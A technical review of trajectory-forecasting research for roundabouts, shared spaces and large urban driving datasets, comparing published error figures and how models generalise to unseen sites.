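Even when a car's route is known, uncertainty about whether it will give way can cause forecasting errors just as large as uncertainty about the route. For example, a hypothetical car approaching the entry at 8 m/s would stop after four seconds and 16 m if it braked gently, at 2 m/s², but would cover 32 m in the same time if its driver saw a gap and kept the same speed.

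Schlamp, Gerner and colleagues (2026), in *ROSA*, measured how much it helps to know the exit. They trained a transformer, a network that weighs all its inputs against each other, on one openDD roundabout with pedestrian crossings at every arm. It forecasts vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together. They then gave it each vehicle's exit as an extra input:

| Forecast horizon | Final error, exit unknown | Final error, exit known |
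|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.14 m | 0.14 m |
| 3 s | 1.01 m | 0.96 m |
| 5 s | 2.99 m | 2.36 m |

The exit labels came from where each vehicle actually went, so the gain is about the most this model could get from knowing the route. In practice, a connected car might share its navigation route. Knowing the exit reduces the final error at five seconds by only a fifth. The label probably helps more than this average suggests when several exits are still plausible, because the average includes many vehicles that have only one plausible exit by the time of the forecast.

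Much of the remaining error is in timing, which determines whether a car waiting to pull out has a gap. Besides ADE, *MTP-GO* reports a path error, the distance from each forecast position to the nearest point on the true path, regardless of when the car was there. Of two versions tested on rounD, the one with the lower path error has an ADE of 0.92 m and a path error of 0.57 m, so over a third of its average error disappears when timing is ignored.

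Schlamp and colleagues also tested forecasts of whether circulating vehicles would occupy the area in front of an entry, which is closer to that decision. One second ahead, the model without exit information identified 98% of the occupied entries. Three seconds ahead, it identified 80% and forecast the other 20% as free. A car that relied on these forecasts to choose a gap would need to keep checking as it moved off.

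*Coordination and Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Interactions via Bayesian Generative Modeling* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers that recognise whether an entering vehicle will pass or yield. The best one had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.90 at a roundabout and 0.92 at an NGSIM on-ramp. A hidden Markov model, a much older type of model, scored 0.87 at the roundabout but only 0.72 at the ramp. Yielding was thus no harder for the simple model to recognise at the roundabout than at the ramp, perhaps because a driver who is about to yield is often already slowing down. Forecasting yielding several seconds earlier is harder.

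Hasan and colleagues show how much of a highway design may need to change for roundabouts. They started from convolutional social pooling, the NGSIM model with a three-lane grid and six manoeuvres. They dropped the grid, which they thought unsuited to a roundabout, and replaced the six manoeuvres with 24, one for each combination of eight target sections of the roundabout and three speed choices (slowing down, speeding up or holding speed). Each manoeuvre had a typical path, which the network adjusted.

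On one rounD roundabout, a version of the model using only positions from two seconds of history had an RMSE of 4.92 m when forecasting four seconds ahead. Adding each car's heading reduced the error to 4.02 m, adding manoeuvre recognition reduced it to 3.31 m, and adding typical paths reduced it to 3.08 m. The model learned to forecast roundabout traffic, but it relied on target sections drawn for that site, which someone would have to redraw for a new roundabout.

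### What happens at a roundabout left out of training

*Predicting Vehicles Trajectories in Urban Scenarios with Transformer Networks and Augmented Information* (Quintanar, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to test one forecaster across highways, intersections and roundabouts. Its basic model is a transformer that uses only each vehicle's own movements, without information about neighbours or a map. It takes 3.2 seconds of movement and makes a single forecast for the next 4.8 seconds.

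| Trained on | Tested on | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD | highD | 1.19 m | 2.96 m |
| rounD, mixed recordings | rounD | 1.88 m | 4.85 m |
| Two rounD roundabouts | The third | 6.59–6.68 m | 16.71–17.04 m |
| INTERACTION roundabouts, mixed recordings | INTERACTION roundabouts | 2.75 m | 7.78 m |
| Four INTERACTION roundabouts | The fifth (two tried) | 4.27–4.46 m | 11.63–11.65 m |
| rounD | INTERACTION roundabouts | 3.19 m | 8.34 m |
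| INTERACTION roundabouts | rounD | 5.30 m | 14.13 m |
| inD intersections | rounD | 5.87 m | 15.08 m |
| inD intersections | INTERACTION roundabouts | 3.34 m | 8.58 m |
| highD | INTERACTION highway merging | 2.45 m | 5.14 m |

When the training and test recordings come from the same roundabouts, the model's error on rounD is about one and a half times its error on highD. At a roundabout left out of training, its final error is three and a half times what it is at roundabouts included in training. This is about the same as the 17.1 m that *MTP-GO* reports for a constant-velocity forecast on rounD. The two studies used different test cases and slightly different horizons, but the comparison suggests that the trained network was hardly better than a constant-velocity forecast at a new roundabout.

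Part of the reason may be that the model works with movements along fixed map axes. On a circular road, a car's heading indicates where on the circle it is, so a network can learn that cars heading north-east at this site often leave. That pattern is useless at a roundabout with its exits elsewhere. Westny and colleagues warn of this kind of site-specific learning and suggest describing each scene from the point of view of the vehicle being forecast.

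Testing on a single held-out site is weak evidence of how well a method generalises, because some sites are harder than others. When Quintanar and colleagues left out one inD intersection at a time, the final error ranged from 3.85 to 17.22 m. The effect of the sampling rate also varied by site. Using five positions a second instead of 2.5 reduced the final error by about half a metre at two of the intersections but increased it by 1.5 and 3.5 m at the other two.

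Oddly, the model did better on INTERACTION's roundabouts after training on rounD (8.34 m) than after training on INTERACTION's other roundabouts (about 11.6 m). Even training on inD, which has no roundabouts, gave 8.58 m. On rounD, too, models trained on other datasets did slightly better than models trained on two of its three sites. Quintanar and colleagues describe this generalisation as excellent and ask whether varied scenes might help more than large amounts of data.

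However, the table doesn't show that training on other datasets is better than training on local data, because the two kinds of test differed. The tests across datasets used the whole target dataset, while the tests within a dataset used only the roundabout left out of training, which may have been harder than average. The training sets also differed in size, especially for rounD, where leaving out the main roundabout removes nearly all the training data. When the training data did include the test roundabouts, the errors were lower than after training on any other dataset, at 4.85 m for rounD and 7.78 m for INTERACTION.

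The model trained on highD was tested elsewhere only on merging traffic, where its ADE was about twice as large as on highD. None of these roundabout studies takes a forecaster trained on NGSIM or highD and tests it unchanged at a roundabout. The geometry suggests that such a model would do badly, because its training data would contain very few 90-degree turns. Westny and colleagues list tests across different kinds of road as future work.

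Later papers can make progress on new roundabouts look greater than it is. In their overview of earlier forecasters, Schlamp and colleagues list the 2021 transformer's scores for mixed recordings (1.88 and 4.85 m) but omit its 17 m for an unseen roundabout.

### Later tests at other roundabouts

Zhang trained a separate model on each of the four rounD layouts and tested it on all four. The network combines a graph, which links each vehicle to its neighbours, with a recurrent part similar to an LSTM. It observes one second and forecasts one second. The table gives its ADE:

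| Trained on | Tested on type 0 | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | 0.81 m | 0.88 m | 0.99 m | 1.09 m |
| Type 1 | 1.08 m | 0.87 m | 1.29 m | 1.46 m |
| Type 2 | 1.34 m | 1.23 m | 0.28 m | 0.79 m |
| Type 9 | 1.12 m | 0.93 m | 0.57 m | 0.16 m |

On type 9, the model trained there has an error of 0.16 m, while the other models have errors of 0.79 m or more. On type 1, the error of the model trained there is only 1 cm lower than that of the model trained on type 0. Zhang attributes the differences mainly to how complex the traffic is, but types 0 and 1 also have only one recording each, and a model trained on so little data may not have learned its own roundabout well.

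If types 2 and 9 really are the same roundabout, a change in the drone's position or the time of filming was enough to double the error between them in one direction and multiply it by five in the other.

The pattern across layouts is more informative than the exact scores, some of which look doubtful. An average error of about a metre is large for a one-second forecast. The model by Schlamp and colleagues is off by 0.14 m after one second, although it was trained and tested on the same roundabout. In Zhang's results for a simpler recurrent network on type 9, the final error (0.41 m) is smaller than the average error (0.63 m), which is strange because errors normally grow over time.

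openDD allows a better test. Breuer and colleagues reserved all 54 recordings of one roundabout for testing and also defined a test set from the six roundabouts used in training. Comparing a model's scores on the two would show the cost of an unfamiliar site. A harder version removes a second roundabout from the training data, the only other one where some lanes bypass the circle, so that the layout is unfamiliar too. They published no forecasting results on these splits, and Schlamp and colleagues later used only one of the seven roundabouts.

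### A stronger model with a map

The 2021 transformer had no map, so it could not know where an unfamiliar road would bend. Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Features*, tested a much stronger forecaster that does have one: QCNet, a transformer that was among the leaders on Argoverse 2. They compared training on Argoverse 2, which has 250,000 scenes from American cities and few roundabouts, with training on their own L4 dataset. L4 has 90,000 scenes from around Stuttgart in Germany and Sunnyvale in California, including country roads, highways and many more roundabouts. The table gives the endpoint error after six seconds:

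| Trained on | Best of six forecasts, L4 | Best of six, Argoverse 2 | Most probable forecast, L4 | Most probable, Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 0.69 m | 0.99 m | 2.39 m | 3.82 m |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.37 m | 0.60 m | 5.21 m | 2.08 m |
| Argoverse 2, then L4 | 0.70 m | 0.82 m | 2.35 m | 3.17 m |

On L4, the model trained on Argoverse 2 has about twice the error of the model trained on L4, and it has a miss rate of 20%, compared with 7% for the L4 model. The L4 model's performance drops less when it is tested on Argoverse 2, although it was trained on far fewer scenes. Demmler and colleagues attribute this to L4's greater variety, which includes roundabouts but also speeds of up to 150 km/h, compared with about 70 km/h in Argoverse 2. The averages don't show how much of the gap is due to roundabouts.

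The evidence on roundabouts themselves is one illustrated scene, in which the L4 model forecast the paths accurately but the Argoverse 2 model had trouble keeping its forecasts on the road. The map showed where the lanes went, so a map alone was evidently not enough to prevent this. The map may even have contributed to it, because the two datasets divide lanes into segments differently. Further training on L4 reduced the Argoverse 2 model's average error on L4 to 0.70 m, almost the same as that of the model trained on L4 from the start.

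More detailed maps didn't help either. In another scene, a car stops before entering a roundabout. When Demmler and colleagues added stop lines and other details to the model's input, the forecasts shifted towards the car driving in, although the additions should have made the stop easier to predict. Over the whole test set, none of the extra map or vehicle details changed the best-of-six error by more than 1 cm.

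Demmler and colleagues also provide a rough, unplanned test of training on highways, because their Sunnyvale recordings contain more highway driving than those from Stuttgart. Around Stuttgart, a model trained only on Sunnyvale data had a best-of-six error of 1.78 m, against 0.71 m for a model trained on Stuttgart data. On the Sunnyvale test set, both models had the same error, 0.71 m. This fits the idea that highway-heavy data prepares a forecaster badly for other roads, but there is also less Sunnyvale data, which could explain much of the gap.

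### From a simulated roundabout to a real one

Simulation could supply the roundabouts that real datasets lack. In *CARLA-Round*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded 449 vehicle tracks at one roundabout in CARLA, an open driving simulator. They varied the weather and the amount of traffic separately, which nobody can do on a real street. Their best model's average displacement error (ADE) doubled from 0.24 m in very sparse traffic to 0.48 m in very dense traffic. This supports the view that other vehicles, more than the curve, make roundabouts hard to forecast. However, simulated drivers follow fixed rules, so real traffic may respond differently to crowding.

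*CARLA-Round* then tested its model on a single rounD roundabout without retraining. Its ADE was 0.312 m, compared with 0.187 m for a model trained on that roundabout. The paper doesn't state how far ahead the model forecasts, so 0.312 m can't be compared directly with the errors of around 1 m in *MTP-GO*. The model by Schlamp and colleagues has an ADE of 0.14 m over one second, 0.30 m over two and 1.29 m over five, so the horizon in *CARLA-Round* is probably nearer one or two seconds than five.

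The test covers one real single-lane roundabout, and Zhou and colleagues chose a simulated one with similar geometry. The network had not been trained on rounD, so the result does show model transfer, but only between two roundabouts of the same kind.

Zhou and colleagues stress that their model used 344 times less training data than the one trained on rounD. That figure is 108,000 rounD samples divided by 314 simulated tracks. But rounD contains only 13,746 tracks, so the samples must be short pieces of tracks. The simulated tracks last about 21 seconds each and would yield many such pieces, so the true difference in data is much smaller. Their model has an error two thirds higher than that of a locally trained model, but it is still a useful starting point for a site with no recordings.

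### Do the best highway methods also win at roundabouts?

*MTP-GO* tests whether the ranking of forecasting methods carries over from highways to roundabouts by comparing ten methods on the highway dataset highD and the roundabout dataset rounD. It trains the learned methods separately on each dataset and uses up to three seconds of history to forecast the next five seconds. It splits each dataset 80/10/10 into training, validation and test samples, with no site held out.

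| Method | highD, ADE | highD, FDE | rounD, ADE | rounD, FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.49 m | 4.01 m | 6.49 m | 17.1 m |
| Constant acceleration | 0.78 m | 2.63 m | 4.83 m | 16.2 m |
| LSTM, vehicle's own track only | 0.57 m | 1.68 m | 1.46 m | 3.66 m |
| Social LSTM | 0.41 m | 1.49 m | 1.20 m | 3.47 m |
| Convolutional social pooling | 0.39 m | 1.38 m | 1.19 m | 3.57 m |
| GNN-RNN | 0.40 m | 1.40 m | 1.13 m | 3.11 m |
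| mmTransformer | 0.39 m | 1.13 m | 1.29 m | 3.50 m |
| Trajectron++ | 0.44 m | 1.62 m | 1.09 m | 3.53 m |
| MTP-GO1 | 0.30 m | 1.07 m | 0.96 m | 2.95 m |
| MTP-GO2 | 0.35 m | 1.16 m | 0.92 m | 2.97 m |

The broad ranking of methods is the same on both datasets. Learned models beat the two simple formulas, models that use data on neighbouring vehicles beat the LSTM that doesn't, and the two versions of MTP-GO have the lowest ADE. MTP-GO represents vehicles as points in a graph, gives nearby ones more weight, and passes its forecast through learned equations of motion that keep the path smooth. Its developers ran the comparison, although they gave every method the same inputs and tuned each one.

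The five established methods between the simple LSTM and MTP-GO rank differently on highD, the highway dataset, and rounD, the roundabout dataset. By ADE, only two of their ten pairs are in the same order on both datasets, seven are reversed, and one is tied on highD. By FDE, five pairs keep their order and five reverse. Trajectron++ has the highest ADE of the five on highD and the lowest on rounD, while mmTransformer goes from tied for lowest to highest.

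The highway test was too easy to separate methods that differ at roundabouts, but this doesn't mean that highway scores are systematically misleading. On highD, the five methods' ADEs are within 5 cm of each other, so their order there may be partly chance. On rounD, they are spread over 20 cm. Much of that spread probably reflects real differences between the methods, because when the developers trained MTP-GO2 ten times on rounD, the uncertainty in its average ADE was only about 2 cm.

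Convolutional social pooling loses most of its highway advantage on roundabouts. Its final error is 18% lower than that of the LSTM without neighbours on the highway dataset highD, but only 2% lower on the roundabout dataset rounD, where its miss rate is slightly higher (60% against 59%). Its grid of lanes and car lengths was designed for a freeway and describes cars on a circle poorly. GNN-RNN, which represents the neighbours as a graph, keeps a 15% advantage over the LSTM on rounD.

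MTP-GO's developers tested several ways of passing information between vehicles in the model. On the highway dataset highD, a plain graph layer and one that learns how much weight to give each neighbour both had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.29 m. On the roundabout dataset rounD, the plain layer's ADE was 1.86 m and the other's was 0.97 m. A team choosing between them by ADE on highways would have had no reason to avoid the plain layer, despite its almost twofold higher error at roundabouts.

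The 2023 comparison doesn't include CiT or C2F-TP, which led the 2026 comparison on NGSIM. Large highway improvements from methods such as learning from data and accounting for neighbouring vehicles have so far carried over to roundabouts once the models were retrained on roundabout data. No comparison has yet tested whether the later gains of a few tenths of a metre carry over too.

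## Shared space: forecasting where pedestrians and cars negotiate without lanes

A shared space has neither the marked circle of a roundabout nor its rule about who goes first. Cheng (2021), in *Deep Learning of User Behavior in Shared Spaces*, traces the idea to the Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman in the 1970s. Designers remove most signs, markings and traffic lights, keep cars slow (usually below 30 km/h), and leave drivers, cyclists and pedestrians to negotiate. Well-known examples are the Laweiplein junction in the Dutch town of Drachten and Kensington High Street in London.

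### What a forecaster loses without lanes

Much of the forecasting research uses data from a street near a busy railway station in Bergedorf, a district of Hamburg. Pedestrians cross it from both sides, among cars and bicycles, without traffic lights. Shared-space designs also remove lane markings, barriers and kerbs, as Abo-Bakr, Ismail and colleagues (2025) note in *Development of a Social Force Simulation Model for Mixed Vehicular Traffic at Roundabouts*.

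On an ordinary street, lanes show where a car can go, kerbs show where pedestrians are likely to wait, and signals or priority rules usually determine who moves first. Without these cues, a map shows little more than walls, trees and benches. *Off The Beaten Sidewalk* (2020) points out that many pedestrian prediction methods depend on markings and signals, which limits their use in shared space. Convolutional social pooling has the same limitation because its grid is based on lanes.

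Forecasts must also account for how people respond to each other. If a driver expects a pedestrian to wait and keeps going, the pedestrian will wait, but she would have walked on if the driver had slowed down. Each person's path depends on what they expect the other to do. People judge this partly from posture, gestures and facial expressions, as Cheng notes, but most forecasting models receive only positions and speeds.

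### One encounter, forecast separately and jointly

In this invented example, a car moving at 3 m/s is 9 m from the point where its path crosses a pedestrian's. The pedestrian is 4.2 m from that point and walking at 1.4 m/s. A constant-velocity forecast therefore predicts that both will reach it in three seconds.

Suppose the car either continues or brakes at 1 m/s², which stops it after three seconds, 4.5 m short of the crossing point. The pedestrian either walks on or halves her speed, which leaves her 2.1 m short. A forecaster that treats them separately gives the car a 60% chance of slowing and the pedestrian a 60% chance of walking on. Multiplying the probabilities gives the middle column below. The joint forecast in the last column accounts for the effect of one person's decision on the other's.

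| Outcome | Separate forecasts | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slows, pedestrian walks on | 36% | 58% |
| Car continues, pedestrian slows | 16% | 38% |
| Both continue | 24% | 2% |
| Both slow | 24% | 2% |

In both columns, the car has a 60% chance of slowing and the pedestrian has a 60% chance of walking on. Measures that score each road user separately, including minADE and negative log-likelihood, therefore give both forecasts the same scores. But the separate forecasts give a 24% chance, instead of 2%, that both continue and will collide unless someone reacts.

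The difference matters even more if the car drives itself, because its planner can choose what the car does. In the joint forecast, the pedestrian walks on in 97% of cases if the car slows (58 out of 60) but in only 5% if it continues (2 out of 40). In the separate forecasts, the pedestrian walks on in 60% of cases whatever the car does. A planner that relies on the separate forecasts will stop for almost everyone, including people who would have let the car pass.

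With joint forecasts, the risk is instead that a planner might learn to push through because pedestrians usually give way. This would be dangerous even if they failed to give way in only 5% of encounters. The probabilities would also come from recordings of human drivers, and pedestrians may treat a driverless vehicle differently. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) addresses this by using virtual reality to study pedestrians around automated shuttles, and it also uses their eye gaze to predict where they will walk.

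### Many pedestrians, few cars

The public recordings that include both pedestrians and vehicles are small:

| Recording | Place | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBS | Street near the station in Hamburg-Bergedorf | 1,115 | 331 |
| DUT | Intersection and roundabout on a campus in Dalian, China | 1,793 | 69 |
| CITR | University car park in Ohio, staged encounters | 208 | 26 |
| HC | Campus street in Hannover, Germany | 384 | 13 |
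| PINNS | Four sites in several countries | 457 | 189 |

The HBS and DUT counts come from Johora and Müller (2022), in *On Intercultural Transferability and Calibration of Heterogeneous Shared Space Motion Models*. Cheng lists only 115 pedestrians for HBS, which is probably a misprint. The CITR figures cover the 26 scenes that one modelling study used, with one car and an average of eight pedestrians per scene. Cheng counts only 22 cyclists in HBS and 42 in HC.

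The five recordings together contain about 630 vehicles, compared with 110,000 in the highway dataset highD. HBS and HC each last about half an hour. Larger pedestrian datasets exist, but many come from campuses or places with hardly any cars. For that reason, *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* uses recordings of ordinary German intersections.

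Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduce PINNS, the newest of the five, in *A Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes*. They started with over 6,000 minutes of public surveillance video, in sun, rain and snow, and kept the parts where pedestrians and vehicles interact closely. Some sites are crossroads with fairly orderly traffic, while a street in Surat Thani, Thailand, is closer to a true shared space. The vehicle tracks total only 26 minutes of movement.

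### Social forces and a game about who yields

With so little data, one option is to write down rules of behaviour and fit a few numbers to each place. The social force model, which Helbing and Molnár proposed for pedestrians in 1995, treats a person's motives as forces. Johora, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users*, use this form for the acceleration of pedestrian $i$:

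$$\frac{d\vec v_i}{dt}=\frac{\vec v_i^{\,*}-\vec v_i}{\tau}+\sum_j \vec I_{ij}+\sum_W \vec I_{iW},\qquad \vec I_{ij}=V\,e^{(r_i+r_j-d_{ij})/\sigma}\,F_{ij}\,\hat n_{ij}.$$

The first term pulls the pedestrian towards her preferred velocity $\vec v_i^{\,*}$ over a reaction time $\tau$. The second pushes her away from each road user $j$ in the direction $\hat n_{ij}$, and the third away from walls and other obstacles. The push has strength $V$ and fades over a range $\sigma$ as the distance $d_{ij}$ grows beyond the sum of the two radii, $r_i+r_j$. The factor $F_{ij}$ weakens the effect of anyone behind her.

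Forces work well for people weaving past each other, but they don't represent a decision about who goes first. Johora and colleagues therefore add a game:

1. The model plans a route for each road user around fixed obstacles, as if nobody else were there.
2. The forces move pedestrians along their routes in small time steps. Cars follow simpler rules, such as keeping a distance from the car in front.
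3. The model regularly checks for conflicts between road users.
4. If a car and a pedestrian are in conflict, they play a game in which the car, as the faster party, chooses first. It can continue or slow down. The pedestrian can walk on, slow down or pass behind the car.
5. The model carries out the chosen actions, then goes back to the forces.

For the invented encounter, the model's Hamburg settings give these payoffs, with the car's first:

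| | Pedestrian walks on | Pedestrian slows | Pedestrian passes behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car continues | −100, −100 | $C_c$, 3 | $C_c$, 2 |
| Car slows | $C_d$, 4 | −50, −50 | $C_d$, 0 |

If the car continues, the pedestrian's best reply is to slow down (3 is better than 2 or −100). If the car slows, her best reply is to walk on. The car anticipates both replies, so the result depends only on whether $C_c$ or $C_d$ is larger. $C_c$ increases with the car's speed, and is also higher when the car is too close to stop easily. $C_d$ increases if the car has already stopped for someone else or is dealing with several people at once.

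The result is a joint forecast, because the two actions always fit together. But it contains only one outcome and no probabilities, so a planner can't distinguish a clear case from a close one.

Johora and colleagues fitted the model separately to scenes from HBS, DUT and CITR. The table gives average and final errors, which they scaled to a common track length:

| | Hamburg | Dalian | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
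| Pedestrians, forces only | 1.12 / 1.16 m | 1.50 / 2.26 m | 1.19 / 1.79 m |
| Pedestrians, forces and game | 0.75 / 0.81 m | 0.64 / 1.06 m | 0.55 / 0.81 m |
| Cars, forces and game | 1.33 / 3.46 m | 1.22 / 3.04 m | 2.46 / 5.19 m |

The full model cuts the average pedestrian error by a third to more than half compared with the forces-only version, even though the forces-only version had the advantage of cars that followed their recorded paths. The full model also sorts pedestrians into groups with different walking styles, but this explains little of the gain, since using one set of values for everyone raises the average errors by at most 6 cm.

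The full model's average error is nearly twice as large for cars as for pedestrians in Hamburg and Dalian, and more than four times as large in Ohio. Cars' higher speed probably explains part of this difference. In the invented encounter, a wrong guess about who yields produces an error of 4.5 m for the car and 2.1 m for the pedestrian.

The model derives each person's destination and preferred speed from the path that person actually took, including the part it is meant to predict. A car on the street wouldn't have this information, so the model's outputs are not forecasts in the usual sense.

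An earlier version of the model also predicted yielding only about as well as a simple rule that cars always yield and pedestrians never do. In the Hamburg scenes that Johora and Müller held back from fitting, it chose the right action for 38 of 43 cars and 49 of 58 pedestrians. In those scenes, 36 of the cars slowed down and 52 of the pedestrians kept walking, so the rule would have been right for two fewer cars and three more pedestrians.

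### From Hamburg to Dalian

That rule suits Hamburg, where drivers usually give way. On the Dalian campus, pedestrians more often stop or walk around the car, and everyone keeps less distance. With the force values that Johora and colleagues fitted, the push on a pedestrian facing a car 1 m away is about 35 times as strong in Hamburg as in Dalian.

Johora and Müller tested a model fitted to Hamburg traffic on traffic in Dalian. The average errors from this test are not scaled for track length, so they can't be compared with those in the previous table.

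| | Hamburg | Dalian, unchanged model | Dalian, model with local norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1.70 m | 5.61 m | 3.69 m |
| Cars | 4.63 m | 6.90 m | 4.77 m |

The unchanged model's error for pedestrians more than triples. The standard deviation is 9.5 m, so a few very large errors probably account for much of the increase. Johora and Müller then shortened the safety distance, changed the payoffs and removed a rule that made cars stop for anyone already walking in front of them. These changes brought the error for cars almost back to the Hamburg level, but not the error for pedestrians. They based the changes on the Dalian recordings and tested them on scenes from the same recordings, so a third campus might need different changes.

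Abo-Bakr and colleagues found a similar mixture for vehicles at conventional roundabouts. They refitted a social force model from Germany to a roundabout in the United States and judged that five of its eleven shared parameters could carry over, while the other six needed new values. With models of this kind, engineers can at least see which assumption about behaviour has failed.

### How AMENet and DCENet learn from tracks

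Learned models don't need anyone to write down the norms. Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2020) designed *AMENet* to work in places it has never seen, so it uses no map and no image of the scene. It doesn't know whether a road user is a pedestrian or a car either, because its main benchmark lacks this information. It works as follows:

1. It reads eight positions over 3.2 seconds as a series of small movements, which makes it less likely to memorise places. During training, it also sees scenes rotated at random.
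2. It lays a grid of 32 by 32 m around the road user, in cells of 1 m. Three layers record where the neighbours are, how fast they are moving and in which direction.
3. An attention layer learns which moments in this series of grids matter most, and LSTMs summarise both the movements and the grids.
4. During training, a second encoder also reads the true future, and the model learns to compress what distinguishes one possible future from another into a few random variables. When forecasting, it draws these variables at random and turns each draw into a path covering the next 4.8 seconds.
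5. To choose a single path, it compares the drawn paths and picks the one that runs closest to where most of them lie.

DCENet, which Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Exploring Dynamic Context for Multi-path Trajectory Prediction*, keeps the grids and the random draws but also applies attention to the road user's own track.

Both models use the past movements of neighbouring road users, but they sample each road user's future path separately. In the invented encounter, a sample in which the car continues would not be linked to one in which the pedestrian waits.

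The sampled paths may not cover both a pedestrian who waits and one who goes. In six scenes that Cheng and colleagues kept out of AMENet's training, the best of ten sampled paths had an average final error of 1.08 m, and the path the model selected had an error of 1.10 m. If the ten paths had been widely spread, the best would have been much more accurate than the selected one. Paths that are nearly identical poorly describe a pedestrian who could do either.

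### Tests on places left out of training

The main test of both models is TrajNet, a 2018 benchmark with 38 training scenes and 20 separate test scenes. The scenes include plazas, campus paths and roundabouts, and competitors cannot see the true paths for the test scenes.

| Method | ADE | FDE after 4.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 0.675 m | 3.098 m |
| Social GAN | 0.561 m | 2.107 m |
| Straight-line forecast | 0.371 m | 1.266 m |
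| AMENet | 0.356 m | 1.183 m |
| DCENet | 0.353 m | 1.179 m |

DCENet led the benchmark in 2020, but its final error was only 7% lower than a straight-line forecast's, which is similar to the constant-velocity baseline. Social LSTM, the original social pooling model, did far worse than the straight line. On NGSIM, the same kind of pooling had beaten constant velocity by about a third. Unfamiliar scenes may explain part of this reversal, since the NGSIM models were tested on the freeways where they were trained. The reversal still shows that a large gain on a freeway is weak evidence of how a method will do among pedestrians in a new place.

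TrajNet represents shared space only loosely, because pedestrians dominate many of its scenes. Its results aren't reported separately for pedestrians and cars, and neither are Cheng and colleagues' results for four German intersections. A model could therefore do well on average and still forecast cars badly.

Giving a model information about the place itself can make it harder to transfer to new places. MCENet, an earlier model in Cheng's thesis, uses road-user types along with an aerial photograph, a map of where each type can go, or a map of where people usually move. Cheng reports that it generalised poorly to scenes left out of training, and so gave the later models no scene information.

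Cheng also trained a network to detect from video whether a turning car has to interact with pedestrians or cyclists. It achieved F1 scores above 0.96 in Germany and 0.89 in Japan when trained and tested at the same junction. When trained at one junction and tested at the other, it was right only about half the time, little better than guessing. The two cameras had different viewpoints, so this failure can't be attributed to differences in behaviour alone.

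More recently, Peng and colleagues trained and tested Trajectron++, a forecaster from 2020, on PINNS. Its error at the end of a 4.8-second forecast was 1.93 m for pedestrians and 3.79 m for vehicles. For comparison, they list earlier results of 0.60 m and 2.20 m on nuScenes, a large dataset of ordinary city streets, though the test conditions may have differed.

Peng and colleagues attribute the higher errors mainly to the complexity of close encounters. The small amount of data is another likely cause, since the average vehicle track in PINNS lasts 8.4 seconds and a single test case needs eight. Converting the video to positions on the ground also adds an average error of 0.28 m. The team tested only one method, without a constant-velocity baseline, so the results don't show how much the model learned or whether a method that leads on highways would do better.

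## Large urban datasets: forecasters tested on other cities and held-out scenes

The roundabout and shared-space recordings cover few places, so a forecaster trained on them may fail in a new one simply because it has met too few others. Companies that test self-driving cars have released far larger recordings of ordinary city traffic. Three of them are standard benchmarks:

- nuScenes contains 5.5 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore, so it covers traffic on both sides of the road, as *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) notes.
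- Argoverse 2 covers more than 2,000 km of road in six American cities, according to *COTTA* (2026).
- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has 487,000 training scenes from six American cities, including San Francisco, Phoenix and Detroit, according to *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

### Putting the datasets into one format

The three datasets differ in format. Waymo's maps have a point about every 0.5 m, for example, while those of nuScenes have one about every metre. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, removed most of these differences before testing:

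1. They converted every scene to the same file format and centred it on the vehicle to be forecast.
2. They cut every track to eight seconds, with two seconds of history and six to forecast.
3. They kept only information that all the datasets share, such as position, speed and heading, and dropped extras such as vehicle size.
4. They redrew all maps with a point every 0.5 m, out to 100 m from the vehicle.

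They then trained three forecasters on each dataset and tested each trained model on all three datasets. The forecasters are all transformers. AutoBot has 1.5 million parameters (adjustable numbers), Wayformer has 16.5 million, and MTR, which won Waymo's forecasting challenge in 2022, has 60 million. The table gives their brier-minFDE (best of six forecasts), with each cell listing MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot in that order.

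| Trained on (number of tracks) | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (32,000) | 2.86 / 3.06 / 3.36 | 4.50 / 4.68 / 4.48 | 7.38 / 7.16 / 6.89 |
| Argoverse 2 (180,000) | 3.72 / 3.69 / 4.35 | 2.08 / 2.38 / 2.51 | 4.68 / 4.80 / 4.43 |
| Waymo (1.8 million) | 3.10 / 3.12 / 3.73 | 3.63 / 3.60 / 3.23 | 2.13 / 2.10 / 2.47 |
| All three | 2.27 / 2.32 / 3.07 | 1.99 / 2.12 / 2.54 | 2.13 / 2.09 / 2.47 |

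Every model does worse on a dataset it was not trained on than a copy of the same model trained on that dataset, but the gap varies widely. MTR trained on Waymo is 8% worse on nuScenes than MTR trained on nuScenes, and 75% worse on Argoverse 2 than MTR trained on Argoverse 2. When MTR is trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, its error is three and a half times that of MTR trained on Waymo.

For all three forecasters, Waymo is the best dataset to transfer from, followed by Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes.

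### The weakest model at home often travels best

In the same table, when the forecasters train and test on the same dataset, AutoBot comes last on all three datasets. MTR leads on two and trails Wayformer by only 0.03 on Waymo. The forecasters' ranking therefore carries over well from one urban dataset to another, as long as each model is retrained on the new dataset.

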